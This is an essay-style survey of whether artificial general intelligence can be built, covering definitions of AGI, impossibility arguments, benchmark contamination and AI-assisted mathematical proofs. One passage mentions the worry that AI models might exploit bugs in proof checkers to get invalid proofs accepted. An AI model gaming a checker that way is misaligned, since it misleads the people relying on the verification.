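# Whether artificial general intelligence can be built, and whether it arrives at a single threshold

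## What AGI means and the three kinds of threshold

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, unlike one that only plays chess or predicts protein structures. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. People disagree about two questions that often get confused: whether anyone can build AGI, and whether it would arrive on a particular date or through a long series of improvements with no clear date of arrival.

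Whether AGI can be built and whether it has a single threshold are largely separate questions. An engineer might expect machines to match people at everything by 2040, but one skill at a time, with translation early and nursing last. She thinks AGI is achievable but denies that it has a threshold. A philosopher might hold that general intelligence needs consciousness, that consciousness is either present or absent, and that no computer will ever have it. He thinks there is a sharp threshold that no machine will cross. Similarly, smooth progress is no reason to think machines will stop short of the human level, nor is fast progress a reason to expect a jump at the end.

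### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which warns about future arms races. Gubrud used the term for systems that equal or outdo the brain in speed and complexity, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples include managing a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. He did not require the machine to be conscious or to resemble a brain.

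Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. In 2001 or 2002 (the participants' dates differ), Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". In MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel explained that he found the title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too. He asked friends by email for a better one, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for not using the existing term "strong AI". Philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to people who had built a very strong chess player. He learned of Gubrud's paper only years later.

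*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the book's own definition, which requires some self-understanding, autonomous self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when its makers built it. Gubrud had instead defined AGI by the work it could do. So the term had two rather different meanings almost from the start: a replacement for human brains in industry and war, and a certain kind of mind.

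The term AGI was also a criticism of the field. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), describes it as an attempt to return to AI's original goal after years of single-task systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone else's work.

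Companies then took up the term. OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter, as The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* reported in April 2018. Brockman and Sutskever, in *The OpenAI Mission*, repeated the charter's definition almost word for word when they announced a new corporate structure for raising capital. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans". By September 2026, Greg Brockman, the company's president, was calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" while welcoming reporters to the AGI era, according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

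### Four definitions, four arrivals

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is concrete but hard to apply. "Most" might mean most occupations, most tasks or most wages, and the mix of paid work changes as machines take over parts of it. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that compares nine earlier definitions, adds that some intelligent activity has no clear price, and that a system creates economic value only once somebody deploys it. Law or custom could keep a machine out of a job it is able to do. The objection about deployment matters less if "outperform" refers to results in a trial rather than in the labor market.

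An economic measure doesn't need a threshold either. *agi (disambiguation)*, from jasmi.news, describes the "employment test" that AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed, which measures progress as the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems on two axes, performance and breadth, instead of a single scale. They measure performance against adults who have the skill in question. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, a "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one is better than everyone. Breadth is either narrow or general. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, however well it does on a few. They rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT "Emerging AGI".

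This scheme deliberately sets no single point at which AGI arrives. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of families of definitions, describes it as a structured space for locating systems, without a single threshold. Morris and colleagues say that "Competent AGI" matches many older definitions, while OpenAI's charter is closer to "Virtuoso AGI", two levels higher. A system could therefore count as AGI by the common academic standard but fall well short of OpenAI's.

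François Chollet's definition differs more deeply because he considers skill the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that with unlimited training data, a developer can raise a system's skill at a task to any level without making it better at handling novelty. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the outset, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks lie from that experience. By this definition, a student who learns chess in a week shows more intelligence than one who takes ten years to reach the same strength.

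The definition sets no cut-off, but AGI would most naturally count as having arrived when a machine could pick up new skills as efficiently as people do, over as wide a range. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), presents a few before-and-after pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that reasoning models score close to the maximum on the first version, and that harder successors followed. It is doubtful that any such puzzle could mark the arrival of general intelligence. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) that there is nothing general about ARC. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) uses a dialogue to raise a milder objection to the definition itself, that efficient learning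 is surely a sign of intelligence but the everyday notion of intelligence probably doesn't reduce to it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the most exact threshold. It defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". The test covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results. These include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% is AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scored 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% overall but have a form of amnesia if it scored zero on long-term memory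 storage.

Suppose that amnesiac system does most office work well, as long as its users give it notes on everything that happened before. It is not AGI under the Hendrycks definition, but it might be under OpenAI's if the notes work well enough for it to outperform human staff. Chollet would ask how much training it needed to reach that level.

"Human level" also depends on which humans are used for comparison. Morris and colleagues compare a system with people who have the relevant skill. Three years later, Burnell and colleagues at the same company proposed a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, tested on ten mental faculties. Such groups can differ enormously in ability. Most American adults know almost no Japanese, for example, so a system could translate it better than half of them and still translate very badly.

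Most definitions of AGI don't require physical ability. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car, but robots lagged behind, and according to Mitchell common definitions lost their connection with the physical world. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skills and touch. Morris and colleagues count physical ability as extra generality but don't require it. Chollet's definition would cover physical skills if the range of tasks included them, though ARC has none. Only OpenAI's wording, read plainly, includes physical skills, since a great deal of paid work is manual. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include them, given that the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

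### Generality and level

A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The first large language models were barely articulate, yet a user could ask them about almost anything. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, uses this pair to show that how *good* a system is and how *broad* it is are separate dimensions. (Morris and colleagues don't count a calculator as AI at all. Their example of a superhuman narrow system is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.)

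A little notation makes the consequence clearer. Let p(t) be a system's performance on task t, as a percentile of skilled adults, and pick a level L. The system's generality at that level is then

G(L) = the share of cognitive tasks on which p(t) ≥ L.

For the calculator, G is tiny and stays the same even when L rises to superhuman. For the early language model, G is large when L is low and falls almost to zero as L rises. Calling a system AGI means choosing a level L\* and a share g\*, and claiming that G(L\*) ≥ g\*. Neither number is determined by the system itself. Morris and colleagues leave g\* open, suggesting only that it should be very high and probably below 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose a separate graded scale for breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the DeepMind grid treats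 generality as all or nothing.

Much of the disagreement over dates is about where to set L\*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google sets it low and puts AGI at the point where machines acquired language. At the other extreme, one of the definitions collected in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires a machine to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, which is close to what others call superintelligence. Goertzel, who helped to spread the term AGI, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

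The other number, g\*, matters because of jaggedness, the unevenness of AI ability from one task to the next. If a system's abilities all rose together, it would pass a given level on every task at about the same time, and the choice of g\* would hardly affect the date. The more uneven its abilities are, the further apart those times are, and the more the date depends on g\*.

### Three kinds of threshold

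People who argue about "the AGI threshold" can mean at least three things.

A **capability threshold** is a level on some measure of ability at which a system is said to count as AGI or superintelligence. Examples include the 100% score used by Hendrycks and colleagues and each level of the DeepMind grid.

A **turning point** is a level of ability past which events change in kind, for example because each advance speeds up the next or because people lose control. Gubrud's paper discusses one such point, the writer Vernor Vinge's "technological singularity", at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow.

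A **tripwire** is a condition agreed in advance that, when met, triggers a decision, such as a pause, a legal duty or a contract right. For example, OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did. The charter gives as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". That trigger is a forecast, so it could be met before any AGI existed. It is unclear how firmly the promise still binds OpenAI. Its newer statement, *our principles*, refers more loosely to periods of collaboration with other AGI efforts, and the commentator caput, in *Their principles*, interprets the statement as dropping the promise altogether.

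Climate policy has all three kinds of threshold. 1.5 degrees of warming is a point on a temperature scale, the collapse of an ice sheet is a physical change that reinforces itself, and a treaty target is a level that governments chose. The essay *agi (disambiguation)* argues that the public confuses these, treating 1.5 degrees as a single tipping point when there are several regional ones at uncertain temperatures, and that talk of AGI invites the same mistake.

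With AI, too, a person can accept one kind of threshold and reject the others. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a precise capability threshold but don't place the turning point there. They separately define "Recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, and note that strategically important kinds of AI may come before or after AGI. Gubrud took the possibility of a turning point seriously but expected AI to develop through odd, uneven forms, "bypassing human equivalence", so there might never be a moment when it matched human ability. Someone who believes in neither a capability threshold nor a turning point can still want tripwires, just as a country needs a voting age even though judgment doesn't jump at eighteen.

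### The positions on the two questions

"Impossible" can also mean two things. AGI is impossible in principle, like a perpetual-motion machine, if no computer of any size or design could have general intelligence. It is impossible in practice, like a bridge across the Atlantic, if a machine could have general intelligence but nobody can build one with feasible data, computation, energy or money. Cheaper computing could weaken the argument that AGI would cost too much, but it doesn't answer the objection that computation is the wrong kind of process for general intelligence.

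Others reject the question. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, "artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities, some of which work against each other. Goertzel agrees that no real system is totally general but thinks the term is still worth keeping because some systems are more general than others.

| Position | Can anyone build AGI? | Does it arrive at a single threshold? |
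|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | No, on any computer | Never crossed, though the line may be sharp |
| Impossible in practice | Not with feasible resources | Never reached, sharp or not |
| Not a coherent goal | The question has no clear sense | No, there is nothing to cross |
| Already here | Yes, someone has | Perhaps, but holders disagree about the date |
| Gradual | Yes, or something close to it | No, abilities and their effects build up over years |
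| Critical threshold | Yes | Yes, at a turning point |

The table has no column for tripwires because they are compatible with every row. Even someone who thinks AGI is impossible in principle can want a rule that takes effect when an AI system learns to break into power grids.

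## Whether a computer could do what a brain does

The usual argument that a machine could have general intelligence is that a brain is a physical object, physical objects follow laws, and computers can calculate what follows from those laws. So a large enough computer could calculate what a particular brain would do next and send the result to a loudspeaker or a robot arm. This wouldn't require a theory of intelligence, because the computer would only be simulating particles.

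### The argument from physics

A further argument is needed to show that a computer can calculate the behavior of anything that follows physical laws. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed that any calculation a person can do by following fixed rules with pencil and paper can run on a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory. This proposal, the Church-Turing thesis, concerns only calculation. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended it to physical systems. According to the resulting Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computing machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finitely realizable physical system.

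Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the conclusion but set out the argument in three steps:

1. The brain is a finitely realizable physical system.
2. Its state changes according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics, a closed system evolves under the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energy of the parts and their interactions.
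3. By the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate that evolution to any desired precision.

A machine could then, in principle, behave as a brain does. Deutsch specified a quantum computer because an ordinary Turing machine can't simulate quantum systems perfectly in the strict sense he wanted. An ordinary computer can still approximate them, though in general the computation required grows so fast with the number of particles that nobody could simulate a brain this way. But the argument only has to show that one design would work, however much computation it required.

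AGI in the usual sense only has to match what people can do, and it may do so by quite different means. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes simulation from emulation, which people often confuse. One system *simulates* another's behavior if it computes the same function, by whatever method. It *emulates* the other if it also works in the same way, down to the algorithm and perhaps the data structures. A pocket calculator simulates a schoolchild doing multiplication but doesn't emulate her. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Human performance also varies, so a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

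If the argument from physics is right, at least one design works, and more efficient ones may exist. Even if it is wrong, because some process in the brain cannot be simulated, a machine might still do everything useful that the process does. Many people who doubt the grander predictions about AI accept this. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) defends what he calls responsible skepticism about imminent superintelligence, but he says a responsible skeptic must not assume that human abilities have mysterious mechanisms that no machine could replicate.

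### Complex systems and ergodicity

In a book first published in 2022, Landgrebe and Smith object that computers run algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and nobody can get an adequate mathematical model of what produces human intelligence, so a faster computer wouldn't help. They describe themselves as strict materialists and don't appeal to a soul or to consciousness.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish between logic systems, whose behavior explicit equations can capture, and complex systems. A complex system, as they define it, evolves, depends on context, never settles into equilibrium, and has no stable phase space, meaning that the set of variables needed to describe it keeps changing. Its parts interact, and several physical forces act on them at once. All organisms are complex systems, and so is a pair of people in conversation. Science can model such systems partially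 and for limited purposes, but Landgrebe and Smith hold that intelligent behavior needs the whole system to work. For example, a modest dose of alcohol disturbs only part of the brain's chemistry but can ruin a person's judgment.

The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity, a property of a system with a space of possible states, a rule T that carries each state to the next, and a probability measure μ that the rule leaves unchanged. A set of states A is invariant if the system never enters or leaves it, so that T⁻¹(A) = A. The system is **ergodic** if every invariant set has probability 0 or 1, which means the space doesn't split into separate regions that trap the system. For example, a gas molecule in an undivided box will eventually visit every part of it. If a partition divides the box, the molecule stays on its own side forever, and the system is no longer ergodic.

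George Birkhoff proved in 1931 what this property is good for. In an ergodic system, for almost every starting state x and any integrable quantity f,

lim (n → ∞) (1/n) Σ f(Tᵏx) = E[f], summing over k = 0, …, n − 1.

The left side is the average of f along one history, and the right side is its average over all possible states. When the two are equal, watching one history for long enough reveals the average over all possible states. Landgrebe and Smith call a process non-ergodic with respect to some quantity when that quantity's average over time either doesn't exist or differs from its average over possible states.

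They illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. A player starts with, say, $100, and a coin toss multiplies her wealth each round by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average growth factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so the average wealth of a huge crowd of players rises by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going will get about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Per round that is √0.9 ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds the crowd's average is about $13,000, while a player with fifty heads and fifty tails has 52 cents. A few extraordinarily lucky people hold nearly all the money. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge what was going to happen to her.

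From here they move to machine learning. A developer trains a model f by making its average error on n examples as small as possible:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far each answer is from the right one. What the developer really cares about is the expected error on cases still to come, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]. The first number is a good guide to the second if past and future cases come from the same fixed distribution. A spam filter works as long as next month's spam resembles last month's. If the process that produces the cases is non-ergodic, Landgrebe and Smith argue, the distribution in use will differ from the one in training, and a low training error then guarantees nothing. They think this is always so for human intelligence and its surroundings, and that nobody can therefore draw an adequate sample of human behavior to train on.

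Landgrebe and Smith also use this argument to answer people who point to the power of neural networks. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and two colleagues, published proofs that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the capacity to represent the right function isn't the obstacle. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training on finite data would find the right settings. It also applies to a fixed function on a fixed domain, so if human behavior isn't a stable function from inputs to outputs, the network has no such function to approximate.

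They make three objections to the argument from physics. First, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is an unproved conjecture, and in their view modern physics gives it little support, because its models mostly fit artificial or highly idealized settings. Second, even if the principle is true, simulating a brain requires the Hamiltonian and the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, and nobody can measure all that. Third, an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and wouldn't predict the open world around that brain.

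### Whether the argument rules out people too

The gamble is a strange example for Landgrebe and Smith to use, because it is non-ergodic and very easy to model. A short program could simulate it, calculate the spread of outcomes and warn players to stay away. The average over time and the average over players even agree for the logarithm of wealth. Each round adds ln 1.5 or ln 0.6, and both averages come to about −0.053 per round. So non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process impossible to model mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith seem to see this, since they warn that the example doesn't generalize to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. But then their claim that nobody can model a complex system needs an argument that doesn't rely on the mathematics of ergodicity.

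The step about learning has a different weakness. A fixed distribution is a condition for guaranteeing that learning will work, and people often rely on what they have learned without that guarantee. A doctor who qualified in 2015 had never seen a patient with Covid, and she had no guarantee that her training would still apply in 2020. She managed because much of what she had learned still held, such as how lungs fail and how to read a clinical trial. If non-ergodic surroundings made learning from the past useless, her training would have been useless too.

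Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. They are also materialists, so by their own account at least one physical system, the brain, deals with an open, changing world without a complete mathematical model of it. The lack of such a model therefore can't be what stops a machine from doing the same. They need the further premise that a machine could acquire this ability only through an adequate model of the brain, and the earlier point about feathers is an objection to that premise.

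Some of Landgrebe and Smith's objections to the argument from physics are stronger than others. They are right that the principle is unproven, so anyone who says physics has shown AGI to be possible is claiming too much. But the principle may well be true, and they say explicitly that they don't consider the dynamics of a complex system uncomputable once known. Their point about 10²⁶ particles is a very good reason to think nobody will ever copy a living brain atom by atom, but it gives no reason to think other designs will fail. Their objection about reproducing a single history doesn't rule out general intelligence, because a person is a single history too. Marie Curie was generally intelligent by anyone's standard even though she couldn't predict the stock market, so a faithful simulation of her could be generally intelligent without predicting it either.

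It is also unclear which kind of impossibility they mean. They call their claim "modal and universal", meaning that no machine will ever achieve AGI, which looks like impossibility in principle. But they later say that their thesis is compatible with simulation being possible in principle, and that it concerns whether anyone can obtain the models in practice. They seem to hold that a practical obstacle is permanent. This is harder to establish than either a logical impossibility or a present difficulty, because it requires knowing what all future mathematicians and engineers will fail to do.

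Rapaport argued in a 2023 criticism of the book that "cannot" can be *epistemic*, meaning that nobody currently knows a method, or *logical*, meaning that there can't be one. Turing's theorem about the halting problem establishes a logical "cannot". No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith use that theorem to explain the sort of impossibility they mean, but they offer no comparable proof. As Rapaport documents, they write that complex systems don't fit any "known" type of model or any "existing" form of mathematics. They rely on the authority of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the claim that no new mathematics will arrive. Physicists before Newton might also have claimed that nothing like calculus would arrive. One of the textbooks Landgrebe and Smith use for their account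 of complex systems states that such systems are algorithmic.

Rapaport also asks why the model has to be so good. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof can provide, which human drivers lack. A sensible test would be whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total than people do, even if some of the accidents are of new kinds. An incomplete model can also be better than a complete one. A hot-air balloon pilot does better with a few facts about warm air than with the position of every molecule, because the extra information would get in the way. Every model leaves things out, including the ones in people's heads, and Rapaport suspects that these omissions make thinking possible.

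Landgrebe and Smith answer in the book that even an approximation will fail because its errors grow exponentially. Errors do grow this way in many systems, including the weather. Forecasters deal with it by taking new measurements every few hours and starting again. A machine that looks where it is going can do the same, and so can a chatbot that reads the user's reply before answering. Exponential error ruins a plan that is made once and carried out without checking, but intelligent creatures rarely act that way.

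The idea that having no model today means never having one has already been tested to some extent. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argued that no machine could master human dialogue in its full generality, and that AGI was therefore impossible. They named three hurdles they considered insurmountable. Dialogue didn't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model, it was too varied for there ever to be enough training data, and much of its meaning was implicit and so not contained in the words alone. They looked at the systems of the time, including Siri and Alexa, and found nothing close to real conversation.

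Within about four years of the 2019 paper, ordinary people were having long conversations with ChatGPT about anything. By July 2023 Rapaport, who didn't believe the program understood a word of it, conceded that it arguably produced appropriate responses to any given conversation taken as a whole, which the book had declared impossible. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that fluent chat still falls short of *full* generality, and in some respects it does. But engineers achieved most of what the paper had ruled out by training an imperfect model on a great deal of text, without anyone solving the mathematics of complex systems. It is hard to be confident that the rest won't be achieved the same way.

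### Leaked answers and new proofs

If general intelligence in machines is impossible, the rapid rise in test scores needs another explanation. Landgrebe and Smith think the tests are largely broken. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real open-source projects. In each problem, a model has to fix a reported fault, and it succeeds if its fix passes the project's own tests. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, became standard in announcements of new models, with the top scores near 80%.

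In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting the score. According to Landgrebe and Smith, OpenAI's evaluations team had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working solutions. The team also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. The answers, or the projects containing them, had been on the public internet and ended up in the training data, a problem called **contamination**.

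The two faults push the score in opposite directions. Contamination raises it because a model gets credit for remembering, while tests that reject correct work lower it. OpenAI audited problems the model had trouble with, which is where such tests would turn up, so the 59.4% can't be used to estimate how many problems in the whole set are defective, let alone how many successes were fake. The audit does show that the score had stopped distinguishing good models from better ones.

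A successor, SWE-bench Pro, includes private commercial code to limit leakage. At its release, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the Verified set. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the new tasks are also longer and harder, which accounts for some of the gap. Leaks affect tests outside programming too. When researchers masked *wrong* options in a multiple-choice test, some commercial models could fill them in, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting contamination is reliable in all cases. Some companies also privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between pairs of anonymous answers, then published only the best result.

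All this justifies caution about scores. Landgrebe and Smith admit that it doesn't vindicate their thesis, since an unreliable test doesn't show that models lack the ability being tested. But they also predict that models will fail on material that developers have really kept out of training, because the models can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (a token is a word or piece of a word).

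Open problems in mathematics are a good way to test whether a computer could do what a brain does, because nobody has an answer that could leak. During 2026, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades or longer, and a computer checked most of the results line by line.

In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known statement in algebra. Several independent mathematicians verified it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In August an unreleased version of Claude found a new result about the equation that governs how prime numbers are spread out, while trying and failing to prove the much harder Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic described the resulting paper as an unintended byproduct.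 James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

In September a group of OpenAI agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. They found a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until part of the fluid moves infinitely fast, as Smithsonian Magazine explained. The problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. Landgrebe and Smith's paper, published a month later, doesn't discuss the result.

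Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they become rarer further on. A simple formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis puts a very tight limit on the estimate's error. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a mathematical argument.

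Few people could read all 17 million lines, so readers need another reason to believe the proof. The maintainers of Lean and its main library of mathematics certified it after four checks, described in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), which was published the next day. Experts had already confirmed that the library's formal statement of the hypothesis was correct. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem matched the library's statement exactly. Several independently written proof checkers then accepted the whole argument. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof doesn't depend on any added assumption.

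Using several proof checkers guards against a fault in any one of them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, and that some people worried an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a valid proof. Breitner had not seen one do so unasked. He wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and it was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

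MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) relays Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because this was a collaboration, it leaves open what Claude could have done alone. The Navier-Stokes proof is better evidence of what agents can produce by themselves. Anthropic presents the August result as an extension of other mathematicians' ideas, which is also how humans do most mathematics.

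Companies announce their models' successes, but nobody outside knows how many problems the models tried and failed to solve. This selection matters a great deal for estimating how good the models are, but much less for testing a claim that machines can't do something at all, since one clear success is enough to refute it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who adds that one could reasonably ask of earlier results whether AI was just solving the famous problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis, however, was the problem people had most often named beforehand.

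The proofs therefore refute the prediction about material absent from training, at least on a plain reading. They also count against Rapaport's 2023 claim that when programs like ChatGPT seem to show insight, they are only finding what was already in the data. A proof might be implicit in the existing literature because it follows from it, but every theorem is implicit in the axioms in the same sense.

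They don't refute everything Landgrebe and Smith believe. Mathematics has explicit rules that never change, so it is what they call a logic system, and a model can practice on it endlessly because a checker can mark its work. No such checker exists for a hospital ward or a marriage. However, the rules of mathematics only determine which steps are allowed, not which of the countless allowed steps lead to a solution, and that is why the problem stood for 167 years. A defender of the impossibility thesis can still limit the claim to tasks in which the situation keeps changing and nobody can define success in advance. That claim is narrower than "no machine will ever cope with novelty", and experience could settle it.

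### The argument from Gödel's theorem

An older argument for impossibility also comes from mathematics. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system F leaves some true statement unproved if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer could check its proofs. He showed how to construct such a statement, usually written G(F), which amounts to the claim that F does not prove G(F). If F proved G(F), it would have proved a falsehood.

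The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem separates minds from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose made the argument at greater length in 1989 and 1994. Suppose my mathematical ability consists only of running some program, equivalent to a formal system F. I can follow Gödel's reasoning to see that F's Gödel sentence, G(F), is true, but F can't prove it, so I am not F. The same argument applies to any other program someone might propose.

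The standard reply is that Gödel's theorem shows only that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*, and F can generally prove that conditional statement itself. The human would be ahead of the machine only if she knew that F was consistent. She may have good grounds for believing this about a textbook system, but she has none for a system as complicated as the one that would describe her own brain, which may be inconsistent, since people regularly contradict themselves. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that the argument shows, at most, roughly that if I am a machine, I can't work out which one.

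The guarantee that Breitner's proof checker never accepts a false theorem assumes that set theory is sound. No one has proved set theory consistent without assuming something at least as doubtful. Mathematicians trust it because it makes sense to them and a century of use has turned up no contradiction, and a machine could trust it on the same grounds. A machine also doesn't have to limit itself to what one fixed system can prove. Like a person, it can guess, make mistakes and revise its conclusions. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) argues that today's neural networks won't lead to AGI at any scale, but it also devotes an appendix to arguing against the Gödelian case.

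### Uses that nobody can list in advance

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), by Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, makes a more recent argument from biology that living things do something no algorithm can. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open paint tins, wedge doors, scrape putty off a window and, tied to a stick, spear fish. There is no definite number of such uses and no rule for deriving the next from the ones already known. In their view, an algorithm works within possibilities that its programmer fixed beforehand, while an organism keeps finding new ones because it has to stay alive and things around it matter to it by helping or hindering it.

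Nobody could write out every use of a screwdriver, but a program doesn't need such a list, just as a speaker of English doesn't need a list of English sentences. People don't carry a list of uses in their heads either. In one sense an algorithm can reach all the uses, because a simple program that prints every possible string of letters in order of length would eventually print every use anyone could describe, along with a lot of nonsense. The hard part is picking out the good ones quickly for the need at hand. People do this by drawing on what they know about things like steel and leverage, then testing their ideas. Nothing in the argument shows that a machine couldn't learn to do the same. How much data and computation it would need is a separate question, and some researchers claim to have a theorem showing that the problem is intractable.

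Perhaps only a creature that has to stay alive can have purposes of its own, and a machine has only the purposes we give it. That wouldn't matter to someone who wants advice on opening a paint tin, or under definitions of AGI that compare performance on tasks. It might matter under the definition in the book that gave AGI its name, since Goertzel and Pennachin also asked for autonomous self-control.

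## Whether general intelligence can be learned from data and paid for

Someone can accept that a machine could have general intelligence and still think nobody will ever build one, because it would take more data, time or money than anyone could have. The most ambitious argument for this view is a theorem by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so they don't dispute the argument from physics. They claim to prove that no engineer could use data about human behavior to build a machine that behaves like a human, even with perfect data and any learning method, including those not yet invented.

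### The Ingenia theorem

The proof uses computer scientists' definition of an intractable problem. A problem is *tractable* if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. It is *intractable* if every method needs far more steps as n grows, typically something like 2ⁿ. When n is 100, a computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second finishes n² steps almost instantly, but 2ⁿ steps take it about 40,000 years. When n is 150, 2ⁿ steps take about three billion times the age of the universe. If a problem needs 2ⁿ steps, doubling the computer's speed raises the n it can handle in a given time by only one.

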